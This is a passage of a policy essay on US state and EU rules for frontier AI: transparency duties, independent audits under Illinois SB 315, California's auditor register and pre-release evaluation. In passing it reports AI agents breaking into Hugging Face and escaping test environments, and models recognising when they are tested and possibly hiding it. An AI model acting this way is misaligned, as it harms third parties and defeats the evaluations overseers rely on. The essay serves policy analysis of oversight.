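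A reporting duty might have made the most difference for the other incidents. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face incident, although no law required it to tell the state. Bonta had to subpoena the company about the rest, and according to the complaint, it answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, the state spent part of the autumn trying to get facts that a broader incident law would have required OpenAI to report within days.

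Legislators left liability out of SB 53, but they wrote that its duties add to those in other laws and don't limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. A company that complies with every disclosure duty can therefore still face a nuisance claim like the one in this suit.

### Can a state compel these statements?

A company might argue that compulsory transparency reports violate its freedom of speech under the First Amendment. American courts usually allow governments to require companies to state plain facts about a product, but are more suspicious of requirements to express an opinion on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that X Corp. would probably succeed in challenging parts of a California law that required social media platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

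A summary of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable to a legal challenge than plain facts such as a model's release date and supported languages, because experts disagree about the risk and how to measure it. California could reply that the report concerns the safety of the company's own product and that the company chooses its own thresholds and methods. A successful challenge could remove the risk summary, which is the most informative part of the transparency report, and leave basic items such as contact details in place.

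### Promises that a company writes for itself

Most of SB 53's force depends on what companies put in their frameworks. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credits the act with holding companies to their commitments but criticizes it for having no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

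A company can also weaken the commitments themselves. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that companies would discard their voluntary safety policies once those policies became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who fund multibillion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. A company that began with good intentions would still need that money to stay at the frontier.

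SB 53 makes this somewhat harder, because a company can no longer quietly ignore its framework and has to justify material changes in public. But the company can still promise very little, and the complaints against OpenAI suggest an unwelcome incentive to do so. The Midas Project could point to missing risk levels only because OpenAI had written that each model would have them. A vaguer framework would have given the group less to complain about.

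The main reply to the objection is "trust but verify", Bommasani and colleagues' phrase in the California Report for the approach behind their principles. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) apply it to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state should trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies can then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their practices work. They also think AI changes so quickly that detailed rules written today could entrench practices that don't work.

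This is a good argument against writing a fixed list of tests into a statute. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024, and it has gained some support since then because agents that break out of test environments appeared quickly, and few rules written that year would have anticipated them. Publication also lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with what it has published. For example, Bonta's claim that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive depends on OpenAI having made those promises.

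SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The OES receives summaries that the companies write, and the act gives it no power to inspect a model or question an engineer. The Attorney General can sue, but first has to learn that something is wrong. The act asks large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part, but doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this design by arguing that timely disclosures give the state the data it needs as risks emerge. The Hugging Face case is a fairly direct counterexample, because the state learned of the risk from an announcement that SB 53 didn't require.

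Singer and colleagues concede part of this, writing that California will need stronger means of evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat several basic questions as open, including which companies the policies should cover and how detailed frameworks should be. California can answer some of these as it implements the law, but SB 53 gives the OES no general power to set standards for frameworks. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of covered models and developers, and those changes would take effect only if the Legislature adopted them. New York's office has more freedom because it can write rules.

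Several contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in its conclusions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report, went to Anthropic, another writer joined the OES, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, went to OpenAI. They finished their work on the report before moving, and it calls for stronger verification, which people trying to please an AI company would be unlikely to do.

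The dispute over risk levels shows the limits of what outsiders can learn from public documents. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with the system cards and see that they didn't match. It couldn't find out whether OpenAI had assigned the levels internally, or whether the tests behind them were any good.

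## Independent audits, dropped in 2025 and enacted in 2026

An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could check whether the company had assigned the risk levels its framework promises. SB 1047 would have required such a compliance audit every year from 2026. After the veto, legislators in California and New York included audit requirements in their new bills but later removed them. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, and the first audits under it will begin in 2028.

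### What California and New York dropped

SB 53 had no audit clause until 16 July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added one. The committee's analysis for that hearing, *SB 53* (2025), explains that a third party would check every year whether a large developer had complied with its own safety protocol. The audits would begin only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, as saying that companies would define and publish their own protocols, "and then they will have to follow them". The committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote, despite renewed objections from the technology industry.

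The clause would also have required the auditor to identify in the audit report any part of a protocol that was too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had followed it.

Some supporters of audits disliked the 2030 date because they feared legislators would treat the subject as settled and be harder to persuade that audits should start sooner. The clause lasted about seven weeks, which was too short to show whether they were right.

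By early September legislators had removed the audit clause "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025). Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, and three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless amended. The analysis's summary doesn't link the audit clause to any of these groups. It lists the clause's removal with about a dozen other concessions, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and a rise in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so it is hard to tell how much the groups objected to audits in particular.

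The change got little public discussion in the committee that had added the audits. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), when the amended bill came back on 11 September, Bauer-Kahan allowed two witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes each, which limited main testimony on all the amendments to eight minutes.

New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as having "no analog in California or New York law".

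### The Illinois audit, step by step

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill had passed the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had supported it.

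The audit duty applies to large frontier developers from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Because the test is revenue in the previous calendar year, a company that passed $500 million during 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and have to comply from 1 April 2029.

The company must hire an auditor every year. The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly doesn't set a deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see the first reports until 2029.

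The audit covers only the section of the act that requires a company to write, follow and publish a safety framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal-use risk to the state, and avoid false statements. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the duty to report critical safety incidents or with the whistleblower rules, which are outside that section. An auditor would still see something of how the company handles incidents, because the framework must describe it.

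Illinois will accept a federal rule in place of its own only if that rule requires audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting. Oddly, Congress would therefore have to require a broader audit than Illinois itself does.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring outside specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which in the United States usually means the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover planning and evidence at length, but not how to check a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

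Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's result. The act doesn't define "financial interest" or mention consulting work, so it's unclear whether an auditor who also sells the company advice would be breaking the rule.

The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. It can set strict conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no notes. Because the act refers only to "materials", a company might argue that it doesn't have to let the auditor interview its engineers or use the model.

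At the end the auditor writes a report, which must contain:

- whether the company "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the names of the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
- the method and the kind of information they reviewed;
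- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company makes the redactions itself, under the same rules as for its other documents. A misleading summary could break the act's ban on false statements about compliance.

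Unlike SB 1047, the act doesn't seem to give the state a right to the full audit report. Officials can request the report "with redactions", but they will already have that version. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the Illinois drafters may have expected the state to obtain full copies in some other way, perhaps during a lawsuit.

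A company that skips the audit faces the act's usual penalties. An unfavorable report carries no penalty itself, and the company doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, so a published finding could give the Attorney General grounds for a case. The act has no penalty for a careless auditor, although SB 1047 had one.

### A skipped test and a weak promise

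Suppose a company promises in its framework that before every release, its staff will spend three weeks testing whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The company releases 12 models in 2028. It tests the first 11 but skips the test for the last one to meet a launch date.

An auditor who compares the release dates with the test records will find that the test is missing. The act requires the company to follow its framework, so this is a breach. The auditor's report should describe the breach, give the company's reason and recommend a fix, such as blocking any release until someone has filed the test result.

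The act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material", so whether the company substantially complied is a matter of judgement. The company ran 11 of 12 tests, or 92 percent, but if the untested model was the most capable of the year, it skipped the most important test. Two competent auditors could both report the missing test and still disagree about the overall result.

A second company promises only "appropriate testing before major releases". It asks each new model ten questions from an undergraduate textbook and files the answers. This test would reveal almost nothing about whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. But the auditor finds a record for every release, so it has no deviation to report.

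The second company has behaved worse than the first but gets the more favourable audit. Illinois asks for recommendations on the company's processes "for ensuring compliance", and this company complies. A conscientious auditor could criticise the test when discussing internal controls, but the act doesn't require it. The clause that California dropped would at least have required the auditor to consider whether the meaning of "appropriate" was clear.

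### California's answer to who may audit

Newsom signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires AI companies to be audited. CIO Dive describes the bills as a framework for evaluating and auditing AI models.

Assembly Bill 1405, Bauer-Kahan's own bill, creates the register of auditors that legislators were already considering in spring 2025. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to set up the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit checks the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. A frontier developer that voluntarily hired someone to check its compliance with SB 53 would therefore need a registered auditor.

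To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, a list of the Californian laws it audits against, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard procedure that refers to the standards it applies. It must also explain the basis for any claims about how accurate its methods are. The act doesn't provide for an examination or a licence, and the register must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

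The rules on conduct are stricter than the entry requirements:

- An auditor may not have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not audit its own work, for example a safety process that it designed for the same company.
- Its staff may not look for a job with the audited company during the audit.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
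- The team must have the skills and any specialist knowledge that the audit needs.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. In the final text the ban ends when the person stops working on the audit, so an auditor can sign a lenient report and apply to the company soon after. Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence rules if they comply with their own profession's.

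The audit report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. If the company did, readers would benefit from the required description of the audit's limits, including anything within scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its access. Illinois requires only a description of the method and the nature of the information reviewed.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. The agency sends complaints about accountants to the state accountancy board.

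The second law, Senate Bill 813, changed so often that descriptions of it easily go out of date. It began as a bill about how long occupational therapists keep their records. It then became a plan for private bodies to certify AI models, which would have given developers of certified models a defence if they were sued over harm. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 1 July 2026, describes a version that would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. By then, the Senate had passed the bill 31 to 7.

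The law that Newsom signed omits the commission. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which was also to write the rules for auditors under SB 1047. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It must consider their technical staff, independence and management of conflicts of interest, and write procedures for suspending them. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards.

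The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the bill's text does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Large frontier developers hire an auditor every year | Auditors who check compliance with state law must register | State agency sets criteria for designating expert verifiers |
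| Date | From 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2029 | By 1 January 2028 |
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes | No | No |
| Test of competence | Demonstrated competence and experience of using frontier safety experts | Team has the necessary skills; no examination | Agency judges expertise and methods |
| Pay from the audited company | Allowed, but not tied to results | Reasonable pay allowed | Market rates allowed, but not tied to results |
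| Published | Summary and redacted report | Register entry | Criteria for designation |

Companies will have to choose their first Illinois auditors without much help from California. They need those auditors at the start of 2028, just when California is due to publish its criteria for expert verifiers and a year before California opens its register.

### The case against compulsory audits

Critics can fairly say that there is no agreed way to audit a frontier developer. In 2024 Anthropic worried that auditors would apply vague duties of care under rules written by a state agency. The Illinois law avoids agency rules without replacing them.

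The gap matters less for a compliance audit than for a judgement about safety. An auditor can check a company's records to see whether it ran a test before a release, even without a scientific consensus on biological weapons. Assessing internal controls is harder, but auditors do that in many industries.

Researchers are also working on the standards. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which run from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. It also recommends that auditors judge a company's systems and practices against outside standards, not just the company's own promises. The Illinois law doesn't specify a level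 of assurance, so readers of an audit report will have to work out from its methods section how long the auditor spent and whether it examined raw test data or only read policies.

California's committee gave a shortage of auditors as its reason for waiting until 2030. But few audits will be needed. If ten companies qualified, Illinois would need ten audits a year. Waiting doesn't train auditors either, because firms have little reason to hire specialists until clients are required to buy audits.

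Specialists are scarcer than audit firms. Many of the people who understand frontier AI safety are employed by the companies or left them recently. A rule like California's 12-month limit protects independence but keeps some of these people off the audits they know most about. An accounting firm may be fully independent but unable to judge whether a test result makes sense.

Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the market's small size also makes this problem worse. There are only ten possible clients, so an auditor that offends one may lose a tenth of its potential business.

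Financial auditing has had similar conflicts of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress responded by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect their work. Illinois has banned payment that depends on an audit's results, but it has no clear ban on consulting and no inspector of AI auditors.

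There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

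A pollution reading is easier to repeat than an assessment of a company's internal controls, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But Illinois could copy the payment method fairly easily. It already charges large frontier developers for the cost of running the act, and it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

Auditors can depend on AI developers for access to models as well as for money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

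If audits need this much computing, each of an auditor's options has a drawback. Paying full price would strain a nonprofit's budget, while free access would leave it relying on the goodwill of the company it is examining. Using a competitor's model would reveal the examined company's secrets to that competitor. The auditor could run an openly published model on its own machines, but that model might be less capable. SB 813 directs California's agency to consider whether a verifier has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Under a strict reading, this could exclude an auditor that can't work without the company's model.

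Companies also worry that audits could expose their secrets. An auditor might learn how a developer trains its models or exactly how a test for dangerous knowledge works, and both would be valuable to a thief. Besides the limits on copying and note-taking, Illinois keeps auditors' working papers out of public records if the state obtains them.

These precautions may go too far. California will require registered auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, while Illinois lets a company forbid an auditor to retain anything. A company that wanted one audit to serve in both states would have to let the auditor keep its documents in some form, perhaps under seal on the company's premises. The auditor would then depend on its client for the evidence behind its report.

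Confidentiality can also stop an auditor from reporting a danger that falls outside the audit. In the example of the useless test, the auditor might realise that a model really could help someone make a pathogen. The company may have required confidentiality, and the Illinois whistleblower section protects employees responsible for incident risk but doesn't mention auditors. AB 1405 protects an audit firm's own staff, but only when they report that the firm has broken the auditing rules. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have covered this case by barring developers from using contracts to stop firms that assess catastrophic risk from going to the Attorney General.

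The most serious objection to audits is that people may take a clean report to mean that a model is safe. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, that the bill might create a false sense of security. As the weak promise in the example shows, this could happen even if the auditor made no mistakes.

Auditors also make mistakes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections and about 39 percent in 2024. In these audits, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion, though the opinion may still have been correct. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these accountants had detailed standards, long experience and a regulator checking their work, and the first auditors of AI companies will have much less to guide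 them.

This objection has to be weighed against what people would rely on without an audit, which in California is the company's own statement that it follows its framework. An audit showing that the company ran 11 of 12 tests is better, provided the auditor doesn't claim it shows more. California's requirement to describe the limits of each audit should help, and Illinois would do well to adopt it.

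False assurance would do the most damage if an audit could protect a company in court. Early versions of SB 813 came close to allowing this. One would have made certification by a private body a defence to a claim for injury or property damage. A later one would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Developers would then have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm, so a court can give a careful audit some weight and ignore a poor one.

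### An auditor needs something to audit against

Audits are hard to separate from the other components because an auditor needs suitable criteria for checking a company's claims. Accountants' professional standards require these criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. An accountant can report on whether a company tested every model before release, but under these standards she should decline to give an opinion on a claim like "We take safety seriously" because she can't measure it.

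Illinois put the criteria and the audit in the same section. If a legislature deleted the framework duty but kept the audit, the auditor would have little to check beyond the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements.

The criteria can come from an earlier law, though. California and New York have both enacted a framework duty, and either could add an annual audit with a short amendment. An audit requirement can therefore be enacted separately, as long as the framework duty comes first. California has followed a stranger sequence, since it now has a framework duty and a plan for registering auditors but still doesn't require an audit.

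For now, Illinois may supply the audits that California's law lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states' laws are a de facto national standard because the largest developers operate in all three. A company will probably publish one framework for every state. If an Illinois auditor reports that the company skipped a test it promised, California's Attorney General can read the finding on the company's website and seek a penalty under SB 53.

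## Outside evaluation before a model is released

In the earlier example from Illinois, a company skipped a weapons test in 2028 to meet a launch date. The auditor would probably report this in 2029, after people had been using the model for months. The state could then seek a penalty, but that would be too late if the model had already helped someone make a pathogen.

A compliance audit examines a company's past conduct, while a decision to release a model needs evidence about that model by a certain day, which model evaluations supply. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual method, in which researchers give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They may test what it can do, such as hack into a network, or whether it lies or takes on unassigned tasks. Developers can then fix problems the tests reveal and test again before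 deciding whether to release the model.

Developers already run such tests on their own models. Outside evaluators can bring specialist knowledge and think of attacks that the company's staff missed, but they need access to the model before its release and enough time to use it.

### What the states ask for, and what New York removed

California and New York require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but developers can lawfully report that none were. The annual audit in Illinois doesn't have to include testing any model.

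New York came closest to controlling release. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, from certain kinds of weapon or autonomous conduct. Phillips-Robins and Singer pointed out in *The State of State AI Law* (July 2025) that neither California's SB 53 nor a similar bill in Michigan limited deployment.

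The text that Governor Hochul signed that December still contained the prohibition, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). But she had made her signature conditional on amendments, and the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the prohibition (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the prohibition under "strict liability". The label is imprecise, because a court would still have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, drew a more useful distinction in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, calling duties to prevent an unreasonable risk "fundamentally different" from duties to describe one.

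The original act, much like SB 1047, left the first judgement about risk to the developer. New York would therefore have prohibited unsafe releases without requiring independent evidence of whether a particular release was unsafe.

### The European Union's conditional duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. It doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

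A voluntary code fills that gap. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for these risks, in addition to their own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies:

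- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model whose risks are already acceptable under the code.
- The company looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

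Both exceptions are reasonable. A company that makes a minor update shouldn't have to commission a new study of biological weapons, and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the company makes the initial decision about whether an exception applies, and the comparison with an older model relies partly on the company's own benchmark scores.

Signatories also have to set criteria for acceptable risk and release a model only if it meets them. They send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time of release, but don't have to wait for the office's approval.

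Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the act, but it must show compliance another way, and it has not promised under the code to use outside evaluators.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model or its source code. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

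### Testing by the American and British governments

The United States and the United Kingdom have public institutes that test models before release, but only if the companies agree. The American institute, in the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023.

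In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a framework for these tests by early August. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), it covers hacking capabilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential in September, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did say that his company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model, and called the process "productive".

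A secret test can prevent harm if the company fixes the problems the government finds. But the public can't know whether the company has fixed them, and CAISSI isn't in a strong position to insist that it does. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It dismissed a new director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports.

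PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement might bring the centre more attention and money.

The British institute, AISI, has more money but depends on foreign companies for access to models. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic didn't give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, and said the model was available only to some US organisations. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, including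 Astra.

### What the British tests of Astra could have changed

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, after AISI had tested it. No law sets how long AISI must have to test a model before its release, or what a developer must do with the results. If, in a hypothetical case, the tests had shown Astra attacking simulated computers outside its assignment, OpenAI could have retrained the model, limited access to it or delayed the release.

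AISI couldn't have made OpenAI do any of these things. In California, the release would have broken SB 53 only if OpenAI's own framework ruled it out. New York's original prohibition would have given the state stronger grounds to act, but the state would still have had to argue that simulated attacks showed a risk of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damages. The European Commission could have demanded evidence about a model offered in Europe and, in a serious enough case, restricted the model.

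### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer and can see much of what its staff see. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed later that month, commits them only to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company could apparently keep its promise without letting anyone test an unreleased model.

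Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture could lose other business with Anthropic, as well as the evaluation fee, if its report is unfavourable, though it may well do careful work.

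The companies and evaluators also disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

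Ten days later Anthropic announced terms much closer to the original pledge. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, with limited redactions of material such as customer data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

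METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how private documents can help outside evaluators. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's confidential report put the central estimate just below two and said that more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Brinsa complains that the public got this verdict without the evidence behind it. The correction was still useful, and an outsider couldn't have made it from the public report alone.

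OpenAI followed on 16 November with *OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments**, which names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
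- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

Several researchers thought this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

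Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right to welcome the programme but say that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI chose credible evaluators and gave them useful questions, though no law required it to. But OpenAI and Anthropic each chose their own evaluators and negotiated the terms, and neither has promised to hold back a model if an evaluator objects.

### Should a test come before every release?

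Supporters of compulsory testing argue that only a test before release can prevent the first harm a model causes. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and even a model on the company's own servers can do damage before anyone switches it off.

Anthropic has moved a long way in this direction. In 2024 it objected to letting the state sue over a safety plan before any harm had occurred. By June 2026 Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He also said a government agency should be able to block or withdraw a model that poses an unacceptable risk, much as aircraft must pass inspection before they fly (The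 Decoder's *dario amodeis new essay reads like a cold war playbook*).

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a milder duty, under which at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of a developer's evaluations and risk reports. Reviewing a company's tests requires less access than running new ones, but a reviewer may miss a danger the company never tested for.

Opponents answer that a compulsory test soon becomes a licence. If a company can't release a model without an evaluator's report, it needs the evaluator's cooperation, and perhaps a regulator's too. Delay is the more immediate problem. A company that released 12 models a year and waited four weeks for each test would spend 48 weeks waiting, unless the tests overlapped with each other or with development. Trump called off a first signing of his voluntary order because he didn't want the government to slow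 innovation, and a compulsory test would slow it more.

The limits of current evaluation methods are a better reason for caution. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. Apollo Research (2026) reports that some models recognise when they are being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, among others, speculated in their written reasoning about whether they were in a test. A model that suspects this may behave better than it would in use, and Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding their suspicions.

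Suppose that developers submit 200 models for outside evaluation, and 10 are too dangerous to release. The evaluation catches 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 safe ones. If the law blocks every flagged model, it would stop 27 models, 19 of them safe, and let 2 dangerous ones through.

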